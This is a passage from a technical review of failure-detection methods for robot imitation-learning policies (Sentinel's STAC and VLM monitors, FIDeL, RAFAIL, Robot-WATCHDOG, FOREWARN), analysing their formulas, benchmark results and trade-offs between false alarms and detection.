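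Erratic failures need a faster alarm than progress failures, because an erratic robot can knock things over or hurt someone, while a stalled robot can usually wait a few seconds. Agia and colleagues therefore use a fast statistical monitor for erratic failures and a slow VLM for progress failures.

### The action-consistency score

The fast monitor is called STAC, for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. It compares the overlapping parts of successive action chunks. Suppose a policy plans a chunk of 16 actions, the robot executes four, and the policy then plans a new chunk of 16. The last 12 actions of the old chunk and the first 12 of the new one cover the same period. If nothing unexpected has happened in the scene, the two plans should agree.

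Two single chunks can disagree by chance, or because the policy has two equally good options. STAC therefore compares many chunks at once:

1. At one call, draw many chunks for the same observation (32 or 256, depending on the environment) and keep the last 12 actions of each.
2. At the next call, draw the same number of chunks for the new observation and keep the first 12 actions of each.
3. Compute a distance between the two sets of plans.
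4. Add this distance to a running total for the rollout.
5. Raise an alarm as soon as the total exceeds a threshold.

One of the distances that the team used is the maximum mean discrepancy. With a and a′ drawn from the old set and b and b′ from the new one, it is

D = mean of k(a, a′) + mean of k(b, b′) − 2 × mean of k(a, b).

The function k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/β) measures the similarity between two plans, x and y. It is 1 for identical plans and close to 0 for very different ones, and β sets how quickly it falls as the distance between them grows.

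For example, suppose every plan goes either left or right, and two plans have a similarity of 1 if they go to the same side and 0 otherwise. If half the plans go left at both calls, the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If the plans are split at first and then all go left, it is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If they all go left and then all go right, it is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. A policy that stays evenly split therefore adds nothing to the total, one that settles on a side adds 0.5 once, and one that reverses at every call adds 2 each time.

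The team set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful rollouts of the same policy. A distance is never negative, so the total never falls, and its final value is its maximum. Each rollout thus reduces to one number, as conformal prediction requires. In simulation, the team calibrated on 50 successful rollouts. For the real robot, it had only ten, too few for a conformal guarantee at a 5% false-alarm target.

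Thresholds set on human demonstrations caused many more false alarms than thresholds set on the policy's own rollouts. The team also manually removed successful rollouts with jittery or otherwise unacceptable movement. This makes the monitor more sensitive, but the guarantee then covers only successful rollouts that would have passed the same inspection.

A running total also rises because time passes. If a typical success takes ten calls and adds 0.1 per call, its total is 1.0. With a threshold of 1.25, a stalled robot with normal consistency would trigger the alarm at the 13th call. The alarm would be correct, but it would come after a typical success would have finished, and a slow success would trigger it too. Römer and colleagues found this length effect in running totals.

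### STAC on its own

On PushT, the simulated task of sliding a T-shaped object into position, STAC was the only method the team tried that had a balanced accuracy above 90%. They did not report VLM results for this task. STAC caught 95% of failures when the robot executed eight actions between calls to the policy, 78% with four and 61% with two. The scene hardly changes over two actions, so even a failing policy produces similar plans from one call to the next.

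Römer and colleagues later measured an accuracy of only 0.71 for STAC on PushT data from the Sentinel experiments. They averaged over ten thresholds and chose STAC's settings with a measure that rewards early alarms, which may explain part of the gap.

In the second simulated task, Close Box, two mobile robots close the three lids of a box. The results show why Agia and colleagues monitor the policy's actions. When the boxes were outside the range of sizes in its demonstrations, the policy still succeeded on 41% of attempts. Three detectors that measured how unfamiliar the observations looked raised false alarms on all of these successes, while STAC did so on 7%.

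The actions contain at least one useful signal besides consistency between chunks. The policies in these tests are diffusion policies, which produce actions by removing noise step by step. The team built a baseline that adds noise to the policy's own actions and measures how badly the policy predicts that noise. On Close Box, the baseline's accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.96 for STAC.

### What the VLM receives

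The VLM acts as a second monitor and is not trained on the task. It receives frames from the rollout so far, about one per second, and a prompt with a detailed description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The times matter because, if the limit is 24 seconds, a half-closed box is normal after 10 seconds but a bad sign after 23.

Sentinel prompts the VLM to write its own questions about the movement of the robot and the objects, answer them, and assess the robot's progress. The team found that the VLM's descriptions were more accurate when it wrote the questions itself than when it was given them. The VLM is also instructed to declare a failure only if the robot is unlikely to finish in time. Its reply ends with "ok" or "failure", and a single "failure" raises the alarm.

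In the experiments, the team queried the VLM twice per rollout. They tried three models, each with either the video or only the latest image. For the Cover Object task, in which two robots pull a cloth over a box, they also tried adding a video of a success, adding images of the finished task, and taking a majority vote over the three video prompts. These are the true positive rates (TPR) and false alarm rates (FAR):

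| VLM and input | Close Box, TPR | Close Box, FAR | Cover Object, TPR | Cover Object, FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest image | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o, video | 0.77 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, latest image | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, video | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, latest image | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, video | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
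| Claude, video and example of success | – | – | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude, video and images of finished task | – | – | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| Claude, majority of three prompts | – | – | 0.85 | 0.07 |

On Close Box, every model gave fewer false alarms with video. A single image of a closed box doesn't show where the lids were before, so GPT-4o could not tell that the robots had closed them. On Cover Object, video hardly helped any of the three models.

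No model worked on both tasks. GPT-4o was good on Close Box but useless on Cover Object, where it judged nearly every attempt a failure. Claude showed the reverse pattern. Agia and colleagues used the better model for each task. They could have made the same choice from the false alarm rates alone, which can be measured using only successes. A user would still have to check the models on each new task. That probably remains true of newer models, since even the best VLM tested by Navasardyan and colleagues did much worse on some sources than on others.

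### Results for each half and for the union

Agia and colleagues tested both halves of Sentinel in four settings. Two use the Close Box task, one with altered conditions that mainly cause erratic failures and the other with conditions that mainly cause progress failures. Cover Object mainly produces progress failures because the policy tends to release the cloth too early. In Push Chair, a real mobile robot must tuck a chair under a table. The VLM is GPT-4o except on Cover Object, where it is Claude with the majority vote. The detection times for the simulated tasks cover only rollouts under altered conditions, where most of the failures occurred.

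| Setting | Monitor | True positive rate | False alarm rate | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, erratic (limit 24 s) | STAC | 0.99 | 0.06 | 14.7 s |
| | VLM | 0.77 | 0.09 | 21.0 s |
| | Either | 1.00 | 0.13 | 14.3 s |
| Close Box, progress (limit 24 s) | STAC | 0.65 | 0.03 | 9.1 s |
| | VLM | 0.88 | 0.11 | 22.0 s |
| | Either | 0.96 | 0.14 | 12.2 s |
| Cover Object (limit 13 s) | STAC | 0.12 | 0.07 | 7.7 s |
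| | VLM | 0.85 | 0.07 | 12.0 s |
| | Either | 0.88 | 0.11 | 8.7 s |
| Push Chair, real | STAC | 0.80 | 0.10 | 9.8 s |
| | VLM | 0.90 | 0.00 | 12.9 s |
| | Either | 1.00 | 0.10 | 9.6 s |

The union catches the most failures in every setting because it includes every alarm from both monitors. But its balanced accuracy is clearly higher than the better monitor's only on Close Box progress failures, at 0.91 versus 0.89. On erratic Close Box failures, adding the VLM to STAC raises the true positive rate by one point and the false alarm rate by seven. The union is slightly less accurate than the VLM alone on Cover Object and ties with it on Push Chair, a test with only ten failures and ten successes.

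Using the union of STAC and the VLM makes sense because nobody knows in advance which kind of failure will occur. Averaged over the four settings, the union's balanced accuracy is 0.92, compared with 0.89 for the VLM alone and 0.79 for STAC alone. The union also avoids the risk of relying only on STAC, which is nearly perfect in one setting and close to chance in another.

Agia and colleagues report that Sentinel detects 18% more failures than either the statistical monitor or the vision-language model alone. In any single setting, the largest gain over the better of the two is ten points, on Push Chair, where it amounts to one failure. The 18% presumably comes from averaging over settings, because the two detectors do poorly in different ones.

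In these tests, the VLM mostly judged attempts that were nearly over. Its alarms came close to the time limit, and on Cover Object they apparently all came from the second of its two queries. The team ran the monitors on recordings, and the reported detection times leave out the wait for the VLM's reply. With GPT-4o's average delay of 14.0 seconds, an alarm based on the first 22 seconds of video would have reached the Close Box robots 36 seconds into the attempt, 12 seconds past the limit.

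The union's detection time of 8.7 seconds on Cover Object doesn't fit the other figures. STAC caught only 9% of the failures under altered conditions, at 7.7 seconds on average, and the VLM's alarms came at 12.0 seconds. Together, these figures give an average of about 11.6 seconds for the union, so it was probably barely faster than the VLM on this task.

### The arithmetic of "either" and "both"

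Suppose one monitor has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, and another has rates of 0.6 and 0.10. If the two are independent given the outcome, an alarm from one doesn't change the probability of an alarm from the other among failed rollouts, and the same is true among successful ones.

Under the "either" rule, a failure goes undetected only if both monitors miss it, so the true positive rate is 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88. A success raises no alarm only if neither monitor flags it, so the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145. Under the "both" rule, the true positive rate is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the false alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005.

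| Rule | True positive rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.825 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Either | 0.88 | 0.145 | 0.868 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.005 | 0.708 |

Real monitors may not be independent. Whatever the correlation, the rate for "either" equals the sum of the two separate rates minus the rate for "both". This fixes the possible range:

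| Rate | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Either", true positives | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| "Either", false alarms | 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.15 |
| "Both", true positives | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| "Both", false alarms | 0 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

The detection rate for "either" can range from 0.70, if the second monitor catches only failures that the first also catches, to 1.00, if each monitor catches everything the other misses. At 0.70, the second monitor adds only false alarms. The false alarm rate for "either" can't rise much above the independent value in this example, so correlation mainly affects the benefit of adding a monitor.

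Under the "both" rule, the false alarm rate is the more uncertain figure. It rises from 0.005 to 0.05 if the second monitor also goes off on every success that triggers the first. Some overlap is plausible because, in Sentinel, a slow success raises STAC's running total and also gives the VLM a reason to doubt that the robot will finish in time.

In Sentinel, the VLM is meant to catch the failures that STAC misses. The published rates are consistent with 52 failures in the Close Box progress setting and 34 in Cover Object, and these counts can be used to check whether the two monitors' errors are complementary. On Close Box, STAC missed 18 failures and the VLM missed 6. If their errors were independent, both would miss 18 × 6/52 ≈ 2 failures, and the actual number was 2. On Cover Object, STAC missed 30 and the VLM missed 5, so independence predicts 4.4 failures missed by both, and the actual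 number was 4. The two therefore behaved much like unrelated monitors. Combining them is still useful, but there is no sign in these results of an extra benefit from the way Sentinel divides failures between them.

Requiring both monitors to raise an alarm would have been a poor rule for Sentinel. It would have caught 30 of the 52 Close Box failures and only 3 of the 34 on Cover Object. Römer and colleagues got better accuracy by requiring both of FIPER's scores to signal a failure, but they expect most failures to raise both scores, whereas Sentinel assigns each kind of failure to a different monitor.

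Agia and colleagues give two further reasons for raising an alarm when either detector does. A more refined rule, such as a weighted vote, would need recorded failures to set the weights, and those weights might not suit a new kind of failure. The detectors also run at different speeds, and this rule lets STAC stop the robot immediately, without waiting for a delayed reply from a VLM in the cloud.

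### Objections and replies

Römer and colleagues object that VLM monitors raise alarms only after an error has become visible. Agia and colleagues accept the delay because they use the VLM for failures that don't need to be caught immediately. This works for a stalled robot but not for every progress failure. A robot that smoothly puts a glass down just past the edge of a table is behaving consistently, but an alarm raised after the error is visible comes too late to save the glass. Sentinel sorts failures by how the policy behaves, which is an imperfect guide to how much harm they will do.

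STAC also needs time, because at the first call it has no earlier prediction to compare with the new one. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tests, on a single VLA, a simpler consistency monitor that compares one old action chunk with one new one. This monitor became informative only around step 8. By step 12, it was one of the two best signals, which had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.79. Disagreement between plans for reworded versions of the instruction was available at the first call, but its AUROC was only about 0.60. The later figures cover only the rollouts still running by then, and the successes among them were mostly slow ones.

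A second objection is that the union may, in the worst case, add up the false alarms of both halves, as Agia concedes in the 2026 dissertation. The Close Box test of progress failures came close to this, with false alarm rates of 3% for STAC, 11% for the VLM and 14% for the union. The reply is that the total stays acceptable if each half has a low rate. For STAC, conformal prediction can enforce a low rate on rollouts like those used for calibration. The VLM has no such guarantee, and it outputs a word and not a score, so there is no threshold to raise. Agia and colleagues suggest voting over several prompts, which reduced Claude's false alarm rate on Cover Object from 16% to 7% but requires three queries instead of one.

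Agia also concedes that the two categories may not be exhaustive. The team's definition covers every failure, since any that isn't erratic counts as a progress failure, but it doesn't ensure that the VLM can recognise every progress failure. For example, if the policy behaved consistently but left a part loose that looked fully inserted, detecting the failure would fall to the VLM, and the video might not show the problem. Agia suggests adding categories or dividing the existing ones further. Each new category would need its own detector, and under the "either" rule every additional detector can only raise the false alarm rate or leave it unchanged.

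## FIDeL: a vision-language model that checks an anomaly detector's alarms

In Sentinel, the VLM can add alarms but can't cancel any. A sequential hybrid instead uses the VLM to filter out alarms. A lightweight detector checks every camera image, and the VLM runs only when the detector flags an anomaly. The alarm stands only if the VLM confirms that the anomaly matters.

Running the VLM only after the detector raises an alarm saves most of the VLM's running time when anomalies are rare. It also suits detectors trained only on successes, whose main weakness is that they flag harmless novelties. But as with any "both" rule, the VLM cannot raise the number of failures caught and may lower it, because it never sees the failures that the detector misses.

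*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) describes a hybrid of this kind called FIDeL (Failure Identification in Demonstration Learning). FIDeL needs camera images, successful demonstrations and a written description of the task, but no recorded failures and no access to the policy.

### A compact memory of demonstrations

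FIDeL divides each camera image into patches, and a pretrained image network (ResNet18 or DINOv2) turns each patch into a vector of features. FIDeL builds its memory from half of the demonstrations. For every time step, patch and feature, the memory stores the mean μ and the standard deviation σ across these demonstrations. The size of the memory therefore doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, and building it requires no training.

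The tasks in the team's own dataset have only 10 to 20 demonstrations each, so each mean and standard deviation comes from 5 to 10 values. A harmless variation missing from those demonstrations, such as a different starting position of a cup, can therefore look anomalous.

### Matching by optimal transport

To score a new image, FIDeL first measures how far each of its patches is from each memory patch. For a current patch q with features x, and memory patch p at step t, the distance is

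C_t(p, q) = √( Σ_f ((x_f − μ_f) / σ_f)² ),

so a difference counts for less in a feature that also varied between demonstrations. Optimal transport then finds the cheapest way to pair up the two sets of patches as a whole. Each patch carries the same weight, all of which has to go somewhere, and the total cost is the weighted average distance of the pairs. FIDeL repeats this for every time step in the memory, and the lowest cost is the anomaly score. (In practice it uses a faster approximation.)

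Suppose an image has two patches, and the memory shows a cup on the left and bare table on the right. Similar patches have a distance of 0.5 and dissimilar ones a distance of 4. If the cup is now on the right, comparing patches by position gives an average distance of 4. Optimal transport pairs cup with cup and table with table, so the average is 0.5. If a hand replaces the cup, it has no similar patch in the memory, and the average rises to (0.5 + 4)/2 = 2.25.

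The method therefore tolerates objects that have moved, which prevents many false alarms. But it can also overlook an object in the wrong place, as Rolland and colleagues acknowledge. Real features may carry some information about position, so the effect is probably weaker than in this example.

Taking the lowest cost over all time steps likewise makes the detector ignore when an image occurs. A slow but normal rollout gets low scores because each image still matches some moment in the demonstrations. The detector therefore can't inflate its accuracy by counting steps, as some predictors can. But it also can't detect that a robot has pressed the right buttons in the wrong order, because each individual image looks normal. A robot that freezes in an ordinary pose should also go unnoticed for this reason. Sentinel's VLM might catch the frozen robot because it receives the elapsed time, but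 FIDeL's VLM would not run because the detector would raise no alarm.

The heatmap uses the same distances. It scores each patch of the current image by its distance to the most similar memory patch at the best-matching time step, so patches that resemble nothing in the demonstrations stand out. A missing object is harder to show this way, because if the cup in the example disappears, both patches are bare table and have close matches in memory.

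### Thresholds over space and time

FIDeL sets its thresholds on the other half of the demonstrations. It extends the functional conformal band by giving each patch its own band, so a patch that the arm often crosses can have a looser threshold than one in a static corner.

At runtime, FIDeL uses the thresholds for the best-matching time step rather than those for the elapsed time. It flags the image if the percentage of patches above their thresholds exceeds a limit the user sets. A high limit prevents false alarms but can hide a small problem, such as a single misplaced screw. The user can also mask parts of the image that don't matter.

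With twenty demonstrations, ten are left for calibration, or five for each of the band's two groups if the groups are the same size. Under the standard conformal rule, five rollouts can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 6 (about 17%), so the thresholds are better seen as sensible settings than as guarantees.

### One passer-by and one spill

Rolland and colleagues show heatmaps for two anomalies in a coffee-pouring task. In the first, someone walks through the background in the top left corner of the image. The demonstrations contain no such person, so the patches in that corner have no good match and light up on the heatmap. If enough patches exceed their thresholds, the image goes to the VLM, an off-the-shelf Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters.

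Qwen receives the task description, the current image, the heatmap and an image from the best-matching moment of a demonstration. It is prompted to identify the anomaly from the two images and the heatmap, and to classify it as benign or a failure. A person behind the table is irrelevant to pouring coffee, so the correct answer is "benign", and the robot continues.

In the second anomaly, the cup spills. The detector flags this too, but its score doesn't show that the spill is more serious than the passer-by. Only the VLM can distinguish the two, because it encodes the knowledge that the coffee belongs in the cup. If it outputs "failure", FIDeL keeps the alarm.

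In a soldering rollout that Rolland and colleagues plot, the VLM cancelled many of the detector's false alarms but also dismissed a few images of a real failure. The VLM receives one current image and no video, so it can't judge whether the robot did the previous steps correctly.

Each check also takes time, but *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* does not report how much. At 15 camera images per second, a two-second anomaly produces 30 flagged images. Pacaud and colleagues measured 0.68 to 4.3 seconds per answer for a VLM of similar size. At that speed, checking all 30 images would take between 20 seconds and about two minutes, so a practical system would have to check only one or two. The worst case is a harmless change that lasts, such as loose screws left on the workbench, because the detector may then flag every image. Rolland and colleagues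 concede that frequent false alarms would slow the system down.

### BotFails

The team recorded BotFails to test whether a monitor can distinguish harmless anomalies from failures. It covers six household tasks, including setting a table and sorting groceries, and four industrial ones, including soldering and measuring a voltage. The *BotFails* dataset card lists 178 successful demonstrations for training and 144 test episodes. Some test episodes contain harmless anomalies, such as an unknown object in the scene, and others contain failures, such as a clumsy grasp or a misunderstood task.

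A person steered the arm in every episode and made the mistakes on purpose. This produces a wide range of failures, including some that a policy might rarely produce, but staged mistakes may look different from a policy's own. All recordings come from one type of robot in a laboratory. The team therefore added a second test, in which the policy ACT did a soldering task by itself.

### What the detector adds and what the VLM adds

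The advertised gain of 5.30% belongs to the detector alone. It is the difference in AUROC on BotFails between FIDeL's anomaly score and logpZO, the best score from FAIL-Detect. Here every anomaly counts as a positive, harmless or not, and the unit is a single image instead of a rollout:

| Anomaly score | BotFails | Soldering |
|---|---|---|
| FIDeL, without the VLM | 0.705 | 0.867 |
| logpZO | 0.652 | 0.826 |
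| lopO, the flow model's likelihood | 0.583 | 0.762 |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.499 | 0.811 |
| STAC | – | 0.536 |

STAC needs a policy's action chunks, so it couldn't run on BotFails. FIDeL leads in both columns, but an AUROC of 0.705 is still a weak signal. With each method at its best threshold, FIDeL leads in F1 by three points on BotFails and 0.3 points on soldering.

The second gain, 17.38%, is for the complete system, and this time only real failures count as positives. It appears to be a difference in balanced accuracy on BotFails. Rolland and colleagues' project page also gives a "weighted accuracy" of 78.65% on BotFails and 77.71% on soldering, more than 20 points above logpZO. This measure weights the accuracy on normal images and on failures by each group's share of all images, which makes it identical to plain accuracy. On the soldering task, FIDeL flagged 85.8%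 of failure images and correctly passed 74.8% of the others. Together with the 77.71%, these rates imply that about 74% of the images were not failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored about 74%, only four points less than FIDeL.

The 17.38 points can't all be credited to the VLM, because FIDeL also has a better detector than logpZO. Giving logpZO the same VLM filter would have separated the two effects, but the listed baselines don't include this combination. They include Qwen alone, but it received the last five images without a heatmap or reference image, so its result can't be used to tell whether the detector helps by determining when the VLM is queried or by giving it better evidence.

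The soldering task provides the clearest evidence for the filter. When harmless anomalies no longer counted as positives, the share of normal images that FIDeL's detector correctly passed fell by 23 points. Rolland and colleagues report that the VLM made up for much of this loss, but the complete system still flagged a quarter of the images without a failure. A robot that stopped at the first alarm would probably interrupt many good attempts, unless the false alarms were concentrated in a few of them.

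*Robot-WATCHDOG*, by the same three researchers, later tested FIDeL as a baseline on the four BotFails tasks with rigid, easily distinguished objects. With failures as positives, FIDeL's AUROC was 0.593 and logpZO's was 0.669, the reverse of their original order. After calibration, FIDeL flagged 54% of failure images and correctly passed 65% of normal ones. Its balanced accuracy was 0.60, compared with 0.58 for logpZO, so its earlier 17-point lead had shrunk to less than two points.

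The new test used fewer tasks and different thresholds. In principle, these thresholds could let 80 to 95% of successful rollouts raise an alarm at some point, so they may suit FIDeL badly. But a VLM filter should compensate for loose thresholds. On the table-setting task, FIDeL flagged 97% of normal images. *Robot-WATCHDOG* describes FIDeL with its filter included, so either Qwen confirmed nearly all of these false alarms or the figures come from the detector alone. Either way, the original gain looks specific to the test that produced it.

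### RAFAIL: moving the VLM's judgment into training

If the VLM's main contribution is to identify what matters in a task, it could do this before the robot starts. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) uses a VLM only to label successful demonstrations. The method monitors relations between pairs of objects, such as gripper and cup or cup and bowl, because many failures consist of a wrong relation between familiar objects.

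The preparation has four steps:

1. A VLM describes the task from images of the demonstrations and lists the relevant objects. Every pair of objects becomes a relation.
2. A second, smaller VLM compares two short clips at a time. For each relation, it decides in which clip the relation matters more, and it also decides which clip shows a later stage of the task. Ties are allowed.
3. Two small networks learn from these comparisons to give every image a progress value from 0 to 1, and every relation an importance value from 0 to 1.
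4. The policy learns to output the same values alongside its actions, so neither the VLMs nor the labelling networks have to run on the robot.

A VLM can compare two clips more easily than it can give one a numerical score. It can probably tell that the relation between cup and bowl matters more during pouring than during the approach, but an importance score of 0.7 would mean little. The importance network learns from the loss ln(1 + exp(−yδ/τ)), where δ is the second clip's importance minus the first's, and y is +1 if the VLM chose the second clip and −1 if it chose the first. If τ = 0.2 and the VLM chose the second clip, the loss is 0.13 when δ = 0.4 and 2.13 when δ = −0.4. A separate loss handles ties.

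At runtime, a tracker follows the objects, and a network compresses the 3D points of each pair into a vector. Each relation has its own RND detector, the kind of novelty detector that FIPER uses, which scores this vector given the current progress. A relation triggers an alarm only if its score exceeds a conformal threshold and its importance exceeds 0.5. Bystanders never trigger an alarm directly, because no relation includes them.

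RAFAIL depends partly on the policy because step 4 adds two outputs to it and trains them together with the actions, though RAFAIL doesn't read the policy's activations. If the policy is already trained, a separate network would have to supply these two values.

### RAFAIL on three real tasks

Schneider and colleagues trained a policy called ManiFlow on 12 demonstrations per task. A robot arm put a cylinder into a bowl, stood up a fallen cup, or poured a ball from a cup into a bowl. Unusual object positions and unrelated objects in the background provoked failures, and 135 of the 178 rollouts failed. Values are per rollout, and ACE, the entropy score from FIPER, was the best baseline overall:

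| Task | ACE, balanced accuracy | RAFAIL, balanced accuracy | RAFAIL, true positive rate | RAFAIL, false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder into bowl | 0.640 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| Pouring | 0.719 | 0.823 | 0.813 | 0.167 |
| Standing up a cup | 0.557 | 0.714 | 0.595 | 0.167 |
| All rollouts | 0.652 | 0.734 | 0.585 | 0.116 |

RAFAIL caught 79 of the 135 failures and ACE caught 63. The difference in false alarms is small, five compared with seven in only 43 successes. On the cylinder task, RAFAIL missed two thirds of the failures, and plain RND did better, with a score of 0.728.

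The complete FIPER reached at most 0.529 here, far below the 0.78 in its own tests. FIPER, RND and logpZO need a compact observation vector, which ManiFlow doesn't have, so Schneider and colleagues had to average the policy's many vectors or take their maximum. This may have lowered the three methods' scores. ACE uses only the planned actions, so it is the fairer comparison.

RAFAIL's importance gate uses the VLM's labels to cancel alarms. Adding the gate reduced false alarms from 30 to 5 of the 43 successes, but also reduced the number of failures caught from 116 to 79. Balanced accuracy still rose from 0.581 to 0.734, because successes were much rarer than failures and each one carried more weight. On the pouring task, RAFAIL was more accurate without the gate, at 0.875. FIDeL's filter can also only cancel alarms, so it too can remove correct alarms along with false ones.

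RAFAIL also reports which relation set off the alarm. For the failures it caught, the relation it reported matched a person's judgment in 93% of cases on the cylinder task and in 68 to 69% on the other two. A robot could use this to decide whether to grasp again or correct the placement.

### Comparing the placements

*Robot-WATCHDOG* uses a third placement for the VLM, which finds and names the objects once, at the start of the task. A tracker then follows the objects. The more accurate of the method's two scores compares their paths and joint motion with those in the demonstrations. This score reached an AUROC of 0.891 on four BotFails tasks, compared with 0.593 for FIDeL on the same tasks.

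| | FIDeL | RAFAIL | *Robot-WATCHDOG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the VLM runs | After a flagged anomaly | Before deployment | Once, at the start of the task |
| What the VLM decides | Whether the anomaly is a failure | Which relations matter at each stage | Which objects to track, and where they are |
| Waiting time for the VLM during the task | One reply per check | None | None after the first 7 seconds |

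Schneider and colleagues give no measured runtime for RAFAIL, which still has to track objects, encode each relation and run the detectors. *Robot-WATCHDOG* needs about 30 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, 23 of them for tracking, so RAFAIL could plausibly run live too. FIDeL's delay matters most when something is falling or spilling. The robot could pause until the VLM replies, but then it would also pause for every harmless anomaly.

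FIDeL depends on its prompt every time it checks an anomaly, so a user can easily adjust it through the task description, for example by saying that the robot should ignore loose screws. But a poor description or a weak model can produce wrong verdicts at any moment, and nobody can review them in advance. With RAFAIL, a person can inspect the importance values before the robot moves, but correcting them means retraining the networks and the policy's extra outputs. If the VLM rates a relation as unimportant during a stage in which it matters and nobody corrects the mistake, RAFAIL will ignore failures of that relation in that stage on every rollout.

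The two systems also miss different failures. FIDeL misses whatever looks normal in a single image, such as steps done in the wrong order, and any real failure that its VLM classifies as harmless. RAFAIL can detect that a cup is in the wrong position relative to a bowl, but misses small position errors, contact forces that don't show in the 3D points, and anything involving an object that isn't on its list. For example, if a hand reached into the workspace, FIDeL's detector would probably flag it and the VLM would then classify it as a failure or as harmless, whereas RAFAIL would react only if the hand disturbed an object it tracks.

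## FOREWARN: judging an action's predicted outcome before the robot acts

FIDeL's VLM can confirm a coffee spill only after it happens. To prevent the spill, a system has to predict what an action will lead to and decide whether that outcome is acceptable before the robot acts. Some hybrids use a world model trained on robot data for the prediction and a VLM for the judgment. *Foresight* and *ContactGuard* also start from a world model's prediction, but compute a failure score directly from it.

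### Why a VLM needs help with the prediction

An action plan is a long list of numbers that specify the gripper's position, rotation and opening at each step. VLMs learn mostly from images and text, so they have little basis for predicting from these numbers what the robot will do to a cup.

In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama VLM to describe a plan's outcome from the current camera images and the plan's raw numbers. On two tasks, picking up a cup and picking up a bag of chips, its descriptions were correct in 37% of cases. Their system, FOREWARN, uses the same VLM but replaces the numbers with a world model's prediction, and its descriptions were correct in 82% of cases. The two versions also had different training settings, including a learning rate ten times lower for the one that used raw numbers, so the world model's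 prediction may not explain the whole gap.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o described only 52% of outcomes correctly, even when it received 16 real images of the completed movement. With images generated by the world model, it described 35% correctly. The difficulty was in details such as which part of the cup the gripper touched.

### Choosing between two grasps

Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup of water and serve it to a guest. Its policy learned from 50 demonstrations that grasp the handle and 50 that grasp the rim, with part of the gripper inside the cup. Both lift the cup, but only the first keeps the gripper out of the guest's water. FOREWARN chooses a grasp in five steps:

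1. The policy generates 100 action plans for the current camera images. A clustering algorithm sorts them into six groups, and the average of each group becomes a candidate. Here, plan A goes for the handle and plan B for the rim.
2. The world model compresses the current images into a vector, called a latent state. For each candidate, it predicts the next 64 latent states, and FOREWARN keeps 16 of them.
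3. A linear layer converts each state into a vector of the kind that the VLM normally receives for a word or a piece of an image.
4. The VLM describes each predicted outcome in a sentence. Plan A grasps the cup by the handle, and plan B grasps it by the rim and touches the inside.
5. The same VLM receives the descriptions and the instruction, and picks the most suitable plan, which is A.

Step 3 works only because the team aligned the latent states with the VLM. They wrote descriptions of recorded rollouts by hand, then trained the linear layer and small adapters in the VLM to reproduce these descriptions. They kept the world model fixed during this stage, having already trained it on 300 recordings per task, including successes and failures.

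Now suppose the instruction warns that the handle is covered with oil. The predicted outcomes and their descriptions can stay the same, but the VLM should choose plan B instead, and no part of the system needs retraining.

Clustering makes rare behaviours more likely to be considered. If only 10% of the policy's plans are good, the probability that six random plans include at least one good one is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. A set of 100 plans almost certainly includes a good one, which may end up in its own group. But if the policy never produces a suitable plan, FOREWARN can't choose one. Choosing takes 3.7 seconds, so the robot has to wait before it moves.

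### Task success with steering

Wu and colleagues tested FOREWARN on a real Franka arm with three tasks, each with an original and a new instruction. The original bag instruction was to avoid crushing the chips, and the new one was to hold the bag as securely as possible. In the third task, the robot puts a fork in a bowl. The original instruction was to keep the fork clean for eating, and the new one was to grip it with as much contact as possible. These are the success rates:

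| Task and instruction | Policy alone | VLM with raw actions | Classifier on predicted states | FOREWARN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, original | 30% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Bag, original | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Fork, original | 10% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Cup, new | 50% | 30% | 0% | 80% |
| Bag, new | 40% | 50% | 10% | 70% |
| Fork, new | 30% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The paper reports 20 trials per method, but every rate is a multiple of 10% and the published error margins match ten trials, so each instruction probably had ten.

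FOREWARN raised success by 50 to 60 percentage points with the original instructions and by 30 points with each new one. The reported gain of "over 30%" is therefore in percentage points. The advantage of about 40% over VLMs that have to predict and judge at once is also in percentage points, since FOREWARN succeeded in 72% of trials averaged over the six rows and the VLM with raw actions in 30%.

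The classifier is a small transformer trained on the same predicted states, labelled as success or failure under the original instruction. It matched FOREWARN on all three original instructions, so a VLM seems to add nothing when the goal is fixed. It did badly on new instructions, almost inevitably, because it never receives the instruction as input. For example, it still favours the handle when the handle is oily. The VLM helps here by letting a user change the goal in words.

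The new instructions also changed only which behaviour was preferred. The demonstrations already showed both ways of grasping each object, and the VLM had learned to describe both. A kind of outcome missing from the training data, such as the cup knocking over a glass beside it, would have been a harder test.

### Accuracy as a failure predictor

Task success doesn't measure how accurately FOREWARN predicts failure. If three of six plans are good, a random choice succeeds half the time, and if none is good, even a perfect judge can't prevent a failure.

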